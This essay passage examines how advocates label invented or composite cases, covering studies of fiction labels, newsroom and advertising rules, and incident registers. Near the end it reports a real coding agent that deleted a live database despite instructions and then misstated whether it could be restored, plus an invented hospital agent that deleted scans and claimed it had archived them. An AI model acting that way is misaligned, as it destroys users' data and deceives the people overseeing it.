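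Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge that Carter was fictional even in the "real" video, so some viewers may have treated the question as one about a plot and concluded that the character was guilty in the story. The groups in the table were also small, with 34 to 48 people each. But a third experiment, which had 223 participants and used a vegan influencer's confession to eating a burger, also found that a warning left much of the effect in place. A related study, *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, showed viewers a deepfake witness accusing someone of a crime and found that giving them extra reasons to doubt the witness did not make the warning work better.

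Corrections that come after the story work even less well, at least on the beliefs it has encouraged. In a 2011 study, Green and Donahue gave people a story related to drug addiction. Some read it as fiction and others as fact, and the researchers then told some of those who had read it as fact that the author had made mistakes or had lied. The story changed beliefs in every group, compared with people who had not read it, and learning about the lie did not undo the change. According to a summary by the Institute for Public Relations, readers tried to correct for the false information but did so badly.

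Labels are therefore partly effective. They usually make clear that a story is invented or a video is fake, and a warning shown in advance can remove more than half of a false accusation's effect. They are much less effective against the false details and general impressions that people take away.

### The teller's reputation

The strongest argument for labelling a story as fiction is that it helps preserve trust in the storyteller. Before their experiment, Appel and Maleckar asked 135 students how much they would trust the sources of different kinds of story. On a five-point scale, news stories averaged 4.15, fiction 2.71 and fake stories 1.70. People don't expect a novelist to report facts, so they don't feel cheated by fiction, but they think much less of someone who presents an invented story as true.

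Green and Donahue found the same reaction to an actual story. Readers who learned that the author had deceived them thought much less of the author, but the story's effects on their beliefs about drugs and their opinions of its characters persisted. An advocate who is caught inventing a victim may therefore lose the public's trust even if the change in public opinion lasts. The *Washington Post* reporter Janet Cooke won a Pulitzer Prize in 1981 for an article about Jimmy, an eight-year-old heroin addict, and had to return it within days when it emerged that Jimmy did not exist.

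The students' ratings also show why reputation alone may not keep tellers honest. Suppose an advocate cares only about being trusted and can either label an invented case as fiction or present it as real, with a chance p of being exposed. Presenting it as real gives an expected rating of 4.15 × (1 − p) + 1.70 × p, which falls below the 2.71 for labelled fiction only if p exceeds about 59%. The 15 years before anyone publicly corrected Baby Boy Blue suggest that few invented victims carry that much risk. This calculation is crude because it leaves out the damage that exposure does to trust in the advocate's true warnings, past and future. A security company or charity that will issue hundreds of warnings has much more to lose than someone who posts one video.

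Labelling could also reduce the credibility of an advocate who uses AI to write up a real case. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) reports that people who saw an "AI-generated" notice thought a text less accurate and were less interested in the policy it described, though their support for the policy did not change significantly. The drop in perceived accuracy was smaller when the researchers first drew people's attention to how common AI writing is, so it may fade as readers get used to AI writing.

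Labelling a story as fiction protects the person telling it more than the people it depicts. PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations* (2026) describes an experiment in the United States and the Netherlands in which viewers largely recognized fake videos of politicians as fake but thought less of the politicians anyway. An invented case about a real company or official would probably have the same effect, however clear the label. *AI 2027* and the Sable story avoid this problem by using made-up companies.

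### Composites are almost untested

None of these experiments used a composite, and a composite needs a more complicated label than a novel. Readers of the composite mother's story should believe that each event happened to someone, but not that it all happened to one woman or that such harms usually occur together. Calling her fictional would lead readers to discount the true parts, while calling her "based on real events" might lead them to believe the combination too.

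The closest evidence comes from a school district of about 50,000 students, where residents argued fiercely over a plan to redraw its boundaries. *Human-AI Narrative Synthesis to Foster Shared Understanding in Civic Decision-Making* (Overney, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes using AI to write short first-person stories from a pool of 2,480 residents' comments, combining three to five comments in each. Human reviewers dropped 66 of the 190 stories and published the other 124 with links to the original comments.

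Overney and colleagues interviewed 21 local people, showing them two of the stories and then explaining how the team had made them. Most accepted the method, often because nobody could read so many comments and because people had checked the AI's work. Five had measured criticisms of the use of AI. One parent was uneasy about the narrator rather than the software, saying "we've just created an avatar parent", and found the first-person voice confusing because no single person was speaking.

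Strangers were less forgiving in a separate online experiment, in which 198 American parents read four stories about school boundaries. Some read composites, and others read lightly edited comments from real parents. At the end, the researchers told the first group that AI had generated the stories. Many didn't mind, and some said the views were still realistic. But one, who had thought the stories were about real people, wrote "I feel I have been scammed", and another no longer valued what they had read. Those who learned that their comments came from real parents often said this made the voices more trustworthy.

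These reactions support the idea that late disclosure can damage trust, but they are weak evidence about composites. Overney and colleagues told people that AI had generated the stories, not that each one merged several real parents' comments, so it is unclear which fact upset them. They collected written remarks after the disclosure but no new trust ratings, and did not report how many people were upset or test a label shown before the stories. The local interviewees may have been more tolerant because they knew the project's purpose and scale, or because they were talking to one of the researchers.

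The links to the original comments are a more informative label, since they let a reader see which parts came from whom. But users opened a source in only 194 of 1,675 active sessions on the district's website, about 12%. When three reviewers checked a sample of 20 stories as the AI had written them, they judged the citations correct only 55% of the time, although they found 97% of the stories believable. Readers who trusted the links without opening them would often have been relying on incorrect citations.

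Researchers could test this directly by giving people the composite mother's story with no label, with a line saying that it combines three callers' experiences, or with the three original accounts printed separately. They would ask them whether one woman went through all of it, and how many calls in 100 include both a long ordeal of wiring money and a hospital stay. If the label corrected only the first answer, readers would know that the mother was a composite but still overestimate how often her troubles occur together.

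## Rules for labelling invented cases and keeping them apart from records

Nobody has tested how best to label a composite, but editors, doctors and officials have had to make rules anyway. Some ban invented people. Others let writers alter or dramatise a case if they disclose it, and a few organisations keep registers that list only real events.

### Bans in newsrooms

The Associated Press (AP), an American agency that supplies news to outlets worldwide, has one of the strictest bans on invented details. Its *Telling the Story* rules out "composite characters or fictional names, ages, places or dates". It also forbids pseudonyms, apart from established pen names and noms de guerre, and staff may not re-enact events for the camera. An AP reporter could therefore write about Deborah Del Mastro's ransom call, but not about the composite mother or a victim given the pseudonym Carol.

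News Literacy Matters' *Why shouldn't journalists use pseudonyms for anonymous sources* (2020) collects similar rules from several other newsrooms. The *Los Angeles Times* bars composites and pseudonyms. Reuters rejects pseudonyms as misleading by definition, and NPR describes a person whose name it withholds instead of inventing a name. The Canadian Association of Journalists, however, allows a pseudonym when it is essential and the audience is told.

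Under its integrity guidelines, *The New York Times* "refrains outright from assigning fictional names, ages, places or dates". When reporters have to protect someone, they should normally leave the name out and explain why. In November 2001 the paper's magazine ran "Is Youssouf Malé a Slave?", Michael Finkel's article about a young West African labourer. The following year, according to a *New York* magazine account reprinted by Adweek, an editors' note revealed that the title character was a composite of several young men, and the paper fired Finkel. Poynter's *Disgraced NYT Mag writer Finkel apologizes to paper, readers* quotes him as saying that his editors had never implied he should break rules, though perhaps "bend them".

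A ban on invented people in a news agency's reports protects readers who see only a copy, because there is no label to lose when someone reposts the story. Readers can also check each detail without wondering which ones the writer changed.

Under a ban, some true experiences go untold or lose the detail that makes them easy to follow. A ban also doesn't stop writers from selecting extreme cases. The Kentucky woman who collapsed during a ransom call was real, so a reporter could present her case alone without breaking AP's rule, even though it was extreme.

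A ban also does not stop outsiders from supplying invented people. Tobitt (2025), in *Times journalists urged to make 'basic' checks after two 'humiliating' hoaxes*, reported that *The Times* of London had published two fake interviews within weeks. One relied on a bogus AI-generated case study from a public relations firm. An associate editor, Ian Brunskill, told staff that they had failed to ask "absolutely basic" questions. A campaign group that sends journalists an unlabelled composite exposes them to the same risk of presenting an invented person as real.

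### Disclosure in medicine, therapy and advertising

Doctors cannot always follow a newsroom's rule, because a patient's age, job or home town may identify them even without a name. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), whose recommendations many journals follow, tells authors to omit identifying details unless they are scientifically necessary. According to ICMJE's *Protection of Research Participants*, a patient who might still be recognisable must give informed consent after seeing the manuscript. Authors who disguise identifying characteristics must give an assurance that "such changes do not distort scientific meaning", and editors should pass this on to readers.

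An older version of the recommendations told authors never to alter patient data for the sake of anonymity. The current rule gives them more room, but readers have to trust the author's view of which details matter. An author who thinks a patient's job is unimportant might change it from welder to clerk, which would mislead anyone asking whether welding fumes caused the illness. The committee added guidance on AI in publishing and on authors' access to data in January 2026, but ICMJE (2026) lists no change to the privacy rules.

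These rules are written for cases with a real patient. The infant Baby Boy Blue was invented, so an editor could not honestly have assured readers that changes had not distorted the original case.

Psychotherapists have more to disguise, since their cases consist largely of private conversations that a client's family might recognise. The American Psychological Association's ethics code lets psychologists write about a client if they take reasonable steps to disguise the person, obtain written consent or have legal authorisation. That provision does not require them to tell readers that a case has been disguised. The association's manual for authors describes several ways to disguise a case, including changing some characteristics, leaving others out and merging clients into a composite. It warns against changes that would lead readers to false conclusions.

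Changing a client's details in a published case protects the client but can mislead readers. For example, a therapist might describe a burnt-out nurse as a teacher. Other therapists could still learn how the treatment went, but a researcher who later collected published cases of burnout among teachers would count someone who had never taught.

Social scientists who use composite narratives have no single binding code, but they usually explain the method in the paper itself, as Willis did. Audit trails like those in the guidebook *Six Steps for Constructing Composite Narratives* also let an examiner with access to the interviews check a composite while the people in it remain anonymous. These trails take time, and ordinary readers still see only the finished story.

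Under the Federal Trade Commission's endorsement guides, American advertisers who present people as actual customers must either use actual customers or clearly disclose that they have not. Since October 2024, a separate federal rule has let the commission seek fines for testimonials from customers who do not exist. Britain's advertising code requires marketers to hold evidence that a testimonial is genuine, unless it is obviously fictitious.

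Unlike the press bans, the American guides also address unrepresentative cases. If an advertisement features a customer whose results are unusually good, and viewers would take them as typical, the advertiser must disclose what people can generally expect. Applied to the Kentucky woman's story, this rule would require a statement beside it that hardly any ransom calls on record end in hospital. But the guides are consumer-protection rules that mostly cover people selling something, so they usually don't apply to a campaign film about AI.

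Some writers on journalism would allow invention on similar terms. Poynter (2012) published principles with an "escape clause" for writers who can find no other way to tell a story. They must show this and be open with readers about the method.

### Registers that admit only events

Editors can keep invented cases out of a register without relying on labels by refusing entries that lack evidence of an event. A well-known example in cybersecurity is the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue, which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) launched in 2021 to list flaws that attackers have used to break into systems. CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities* gives three conditions for listing a flaw: it must have an identification number in the public CVE list, there must be reliable evidence that somebody has used it in a real attack,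 and there must be a clear remedy, such as an update.

The second condition excludes proofs of concept, meaning code that shows how an attack would work. Even if a researcher has written a working attack program, CISA will not list the flaw until an attacker runs malicious code on somebody's system without permission. The attack does not have to succeed. CISA counts code that runs only on a honeypot, a decoy computer that defenders set up to attract attacks, as attempted exploitation because the attacker meant it to work.

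CISA's KEV catalogue is small because the test for inclusion is demanding. When the catalogue reached 1,000 entries in 2023, CISA knew of about 250,000 vulnerabilities, so it had listed roughly one in 250. CISA admitted in *KEV Catalog Reaches 1000* that checking candidates could be "arduous and time-consuming". The catalogue grew by 245 entries in 2025, to 1,484, according to Heise's *CISA catalog of attacked vulnerabilities grew by 20 percent in 2025*.

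In 2026 the US government gave this evidence more weight. A CISA (2026) directive of 10 June requires federal agencies to decide how quickly to fix a flaw based on whether it is in the catalogue, whether the affected system is exposed to the internet, whether an attacker could automate the attack, and how much control a break-in would give. CISA (2026) also announced that it would end its weekly vulnerability bulletin on 28 September, as part of a move away from ranking flaws by severity alone.

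The catalogue's weakness is that somebody has to be attacked before a flaw can enter it. CISA's other factors partly make up for this, since a defender can assess exposure and automation before any attack. The catalogue also leaves out exploited flaws that have no clear remedy, so a flaw's absence does not prove that it is safe.

Most AI harms have no equivalent of a CVE number, so registers of them depend on editors' descriptions of events. The AI Incident Database originally accepted only incidents, which it defined as alleged harms or near harms in which an AI system was implicated. In *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*, McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022) called this definition "eventy" and explained that reports that did not fit it had piled up in the review queue. They created a separate category for these reports, called "issues", which are alleged harms that have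 not yet occurred or that nobody has detected.

The AI Incident Database's current rules date from 1 October 2026. Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, tell editors to ask what happened, to whom, where and when, and whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system. A "hypothetical risk" does not qualify as an incident, but a near harm does if something outside the system prevented the damage. In one of their examples, a bank employee steps in when a victim of voice cloning is about to transfer money. A robot shutting down after detecting its own dangerous movement usually does not count, because its safeguard worked.

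An incident in the database is still an allegation. The database's editors record what public sources report and do not rule on every claim, so they write "reportedly" in entries such as the one on Del Mastro's call.

The OECD's *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (2024) separates actual harm from potential harm. An AI incident leads to harm such as injury, property damage or a violation of rights, while an AI hazard could plausibly lead to an incident. A near miss is therefore a hazard under these definitions, although the AI Incident Database would call it an incident.

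| What happened | CISA's catalogue | AI Incident Database | OECD's monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| A real attack or AI system did harm | Listed, if the flaw has a number and a remedy | Incident | Incident |
| Harm nearly followed, but an outsider stepped in | Listed, if an attacker ran code | Incident | Hazard |
| Researchers showed in a laboratory that harm was possible | Not listed | Usually an issue | Hazard, if harm could plausibly follow |
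| A campaigner made up a story | Not listed | Not an incident | Neither |

Because of these differences, an advocate cannot add the registers' totals together or compare them without first checking how each one treats near misses.

The last entry in the OECD column holds only if the news reports are accurate. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, language models sort news reports into incidents, hazards and unrelated events, then write the summaries. The OECD does not independently verify the reports. The monitor classifies an event as a hazard if most of the articles about it treat it as one. An invented case that several newspapers report as real could therefore enter the monitor as an incident.

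A late correction may not correct the original entry. The system adds articles to an event for only four days, and the OECD warns that it is likely to treat later ones as a separate event. Fortinet publicly corrected the toothbrush story eight days after the first article. If that story had involved AI, a monitor working this way could have kept the false report and recorded the correction as a separate event.

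Counts from the monitor also need care. *AI Incidents Analysis and Trends*, a presentation at a 2026 AI conference, reported that the number of incidents was rising but that their share of all AI-related events in the news was stable. That share is therefore a better figure for campaigners than the raw total, though it still measures news coverage and not how often people using AI come to harm.

### Marking the assumptions

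American intelligence analysts cannot wait for a complete record, because their readers want to know what will happen next. Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203) sets standards for their reports. Congress demanded such standards in 2004, after the failures before the September 11 attacks and the mistaken claims about Iraqi weapons.

One standard in the directive's 2015 text requires analysts to distinguish the information they have from their assumptions and judgments. Assumptions are what analysts suppose in order to build an argument, and judgments are their conclusions. Analysts should state an assumption openly when the argument depends on it or when it fills an important gap in the information. They should explain how the judgment would change if the assumption proved wrong and, where appropriate, name signs that would make them reconsider.

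An analyst might forecast that a gang will automate ransom calls within two years, relying on police reports that the gang bought voice-cloning software and on an assumption that it can obtain recordings from thousands of families. Under ICD 203, a reader should be able to tell the reported facts from the assumption, and to see that the forecast fails if the gang cannot get the recordings.

The directive also defines probability words as numerical ranges. "Unlikely", for example, means 20% to 45%, and "likely" means 55% to 80%. This keeps readers from taking very different odds from the same sentence, but it doesn't ensure that the odds are correct.

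ICD 203 suits a forecast scenario better than the other rules here because it allows conjecture and makes it visible. Separating information from assumption after each sentence of a story would lose most readers, so a scenario writer would have to do this in notes or a companion document. Many readers will never see such a document, as the *AI 2027* team learned.

### Two campaigns that withdrew their pictures

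In August 2015 Britain's Department for Work and Pensions had to withdraw a leaflet about benefit sanctions, which are cuts to the payments of claimants who do not meet conditions such as attending meetings. The leaflet contained photographs and first-person accounts of two claimants, "Sarah" and "Zac". Sarah lost some of her benefit for failing to write a CV, then wrote one and was "really pleased" with how it looked. Zac missed a meeting because of a hospital appointment, proved it, and kept his full payment.

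The news site Welfare Weekly asked about Sarah and Zac, the claimants in the leaflet, under the Freedom of Information Act. The department replied that the photographs were stock images, that the names did not belong to real claimants and that the stories were "for illustrative purposes only". A spokesperson later added that the stories were based on conversations between staff and claimants. If so, Sarah and Zac may have been composites, but the leaflet gave readers no sign of it.

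Zac's account explains a rule, which the department could have stated without inventing anyone: "If you miss a meeting because of a hospital appointment and can prove it, your payment will not change." Sarah's account also implies that a sanction helped her and that she was glad of the result. Whether sanctions help people was disputed, and the department was using an invented person's experience as evidence that they do.

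AP's ban would have excluded both accounts. An advertising regulator applying the British rule on testimonials would also have objected, because neither was obviously fictitious. A label such as "Sarah is an invented example" would have fixed the deception about who she was, but it would not have supplied any evidence about sanctions. For that, the department would have needed to replace her satisfied comments with figures on what happened to people whose payments it had cut.

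Amnesty International's mistake in 2023 was less serious, because its campaign concerned real abuses and it labelled the pictures. Its Norwegian section posted AI-generated images to mark two years since police violently suppressed mass protests in Colombia. In one, police drag away a woman wrapped in the national flag. Amnesty disclosed in small text at the bottom that AI had produced the image. People soon noticed that the flag's colours were in the wrong order and the police uniforms were out of date.

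Amnesty told *The Guardian* that it had used AI-generated images to protect protesters from possible reprisals. It deleted them after photojournalists and others objected, saying it did not want the criticism to distract from the victims. Amnesty had already documented eye injuries to more than 100 protesters in a 2021 investigation, and photographers had taken many pictures of the protests.

The label met the basic requirement of disclosure, but it was easy to miss and anyone could crop it off. The images also looked like photographs, which people treat as records. AP's rules for graphics allow staff to combine parts of photographs, but the result must not look like a photograph and "must clearly be a graphic". A drawing of the woman would have protected protesters just as well, and viewers could have seen that it wasn't a photograph even without a label.

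A realistic fake also poses a risk to a human rights group that a museum or a novelist would not face, because a government accused of violence can point to the fake to dismiss a genuine photograph. The picture of the woman in the flag therefore endangered the credibility of Amnesty's documented cases, even though it was labelled and the claim behind it was true.

### One invented incident, rewritten

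The following short story is invented. It is typical of the examples that appear in talks and articles about AI agents.

> Last spring a hospital in Ohio told its AI agent to cut storage costs. The agent deleted eleven months of scans, including the backups, and told a technician that it had archived them. Ellen Marsh, a cancer patient, learned the truth when her surgeon asked for an old scan.

The story contains the claims that an agent can delete important data and give staff a false account of what it did, and that a patient has suffered as a result. Many readers would also conclude that such accidents are fairly common in hospitals.

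A writer can support the first two claims with a real case instead of the hospital example. In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was testing a coding agent made by Replit when it deleted his live database, although he had told it to change nothing. It then wrongly told him that he could not restore the data. Lemkin published the exchange and Replit's chief executive apologised, so the case is documented.

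| Rule | What the writer could publish | What survives |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on invention (AP) | The Replit case | An agent has deleted live data and misreported it |
| Disguise of a real case (ICMJE) | Nothing, until the writer finds a real hospital and patient | Nothing |
| Composite with an audit trail | Nothing, until the writer has several real cases to combine | Nothing |
| Advertising disclosure | The original story, with a clear notice that the hospital and patient are invented | A mechanism that readers can examine |
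| CISA's catalogue | Nothing, because no attacker exploited a flaw | Nothing |
| AI Incident Database | The Replit case as an incident, or a sourced concern about hospital agents as an issue | A harm that happened, or a harm that might |
| OECD's hazards | A report that a real hospital lets an agent delete scans and keeps no separate copy | A real circumstance that could plausibly lead to harm |

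The OECD row requires some fieldwork. Nothing can go wrong in an invented hospital, so it is not a hazard, but a real hospital with the same arrangement is a hazard even if it has not yet lost a scan. A writer who phoned ten hospitals and asked who could delete their backups would have a stronger warning than Ellen Marsh's story, and a hospital could possibly act on it the same day.

ICD 203 would let the writer keep the hospital as a forecast. It might read like this, with a made-up probability:

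- **Information:** In July 2025 a coding agent deleted a customer's live database and wrongly told him that he could not restore it.
- **Assumptions:** Hospitals will give similar agents permission to delete scans, and some will keep no copy that the agent cannot reach.
- **Judgment:** An agent is unlikely (20–45%) to destroy patient records at an American hospital in the next two years.
- **What would change this:** A survey showing that nearly all hospitals keep separate copies would lower the estimate. Reports of agents deleting hospital files that staff then recovered would raise it.

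This version is much duller than the original and leaves out Ellen Marsh. But a hospital manager can now see that the danger depends on a separate copy, which the story mentions only in passing. Someone who doubts the forecast can also dispute a particular assumption, whereas a critic of the original could only say that the events had not happened.

The writer could still put Ellen Marsh back beside the forecast, labelled as an illustration. Her case would show what the forecast might mean for one person, while the evidence for the forecast would stay in the list.

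### Objections to strict rules

Creative writers often defend composites as a way to protect people's privacy. Creative Nonfiction's *Composite Characters* describes authors who write about friends and relatives who never asked to appear in a book and who expect their confidences to stay private. Fraud victims and companies that have suffered break-ins may have equally good reasons for wanting privacy.

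Writers can usually protect someone's privacy by leaving details out, without inventing any. Steve Coll, then dean of Columbia University's journalism school, told an interviewer quoted by News Literacy Matters that he would rather call someone "the soldier" or "the officer" than invent a name. He described a pseudonym as "affirmative fiction". After *Rolling Stone* published a discredited account of a campus rape, Poynter (2015) likewise argued that leaving out a name distorts a report less than adding a false one.

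Victims can also decide how much to reveal. ProPublica's *How We Worked With Survivors of Sexual Assault in Alaska* explains that the people it profiled could use a full name, a first name, initials or no name, and could choose how recognisable they were in their portraits. This takes longer than inventing a character, but it gives victims the control that a writer has over a composite.

Leaving out a name does not always hide a person's identity. In a small town, "a woman who lost $9,000 in the supermarket car park" may be enough to identify her. She might reasonably prefer a composite to being exposed or having her story left out. The writer should then tell readers that the story combines several people, and avoid combining harms that never occurred together.

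Experiments on labels suggest that advocates rarely have to choose between honesty and effect when they use invented cases. Readers told that a story was fiction changed their opinions about as much as readers told that it was true, so an advocate who wants to change attitudes can label an invented case without losing much influence.

A ban on invented cases weakens a campaign more than labelling them does, since it removes the character altogether. The experiments also tested people who had already been given the story to read. Online, a campaigner first has to persuade people to click, and "An AI deleted this patient's scans" may well get more clicks than "An AI could delete a patient's scans". The accurate headline could therefore lose readers, and nobody seems to have measured this for technology risk. But a campaigner who chooses the false headline for this reason is relying on people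 believing it, which is the deception the rules exist to prevent.

A campaign group that labels its invented stories may face a company, a government or a rival group that does not. This worry has some basis, since the benefits leaflet came from a government department and the fake case study in *The Times* came from a public relations firm.

However, campaigners can benefit from their own rule even if their opponents do not cooperate. A critic who exposes one invented victim can use it to cast doubt on every real victim in the same campaign. Careless opponents are open to the same attack, and a group with a published rule can make it without embarrassment.

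The objection is stronger where fabrications are exposed rarely or slowly, as with the invented infant in the paediatric journal. An unscrupulous group may then benefit for years. Voluntary codes cannot solve this, which is why advertisers face regulators as well as professional guidelines. Governments have good reason to hesitate before policing speech in political and charitable campaigns, so journalists and platforms would have to do more of the checking there.

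### Whether any campaign group has such a rule

No prominent AI safety or cybersecurity campaign group appears to publish rules for when it will use composites or invented cases and how it will label them. Some individual works label their stories, including the overview by Hendrycks and colleagues and Citrini Research's memo. Particular writers chose those labels, so readers can't infer from them whether the next video or leaflet will label its stories.

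Some related rules partly cover invented cases. Dupuis and Renaud's principles for frightening security messages restrict deception and call for debriefing, but they are advice to researchers. In 2023 Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include AI companies, news organisations and campaigners, published a framework for responsible use of synthetic media. It encourages people who make or share AI-generated images, sound and video to say that AI made them. The framework would cover Amnesty's pictures but not the story of Ellen Marsh, which a person could write without AI.

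Charity regulation offers a better model. The 2019 edition of Britain's Code of Fundraising Practice let charities change details in a real person's story if they made this clear and could prove that the story represented a real situation. An AI or security group could adopt that rule almost unchanged for disguised cases and composites. Invented cases and forecast scenarios do not represent situations that have occurred, so the group would need to add a rule requiring a label inside the story itself and a link to any evidence that supports it.
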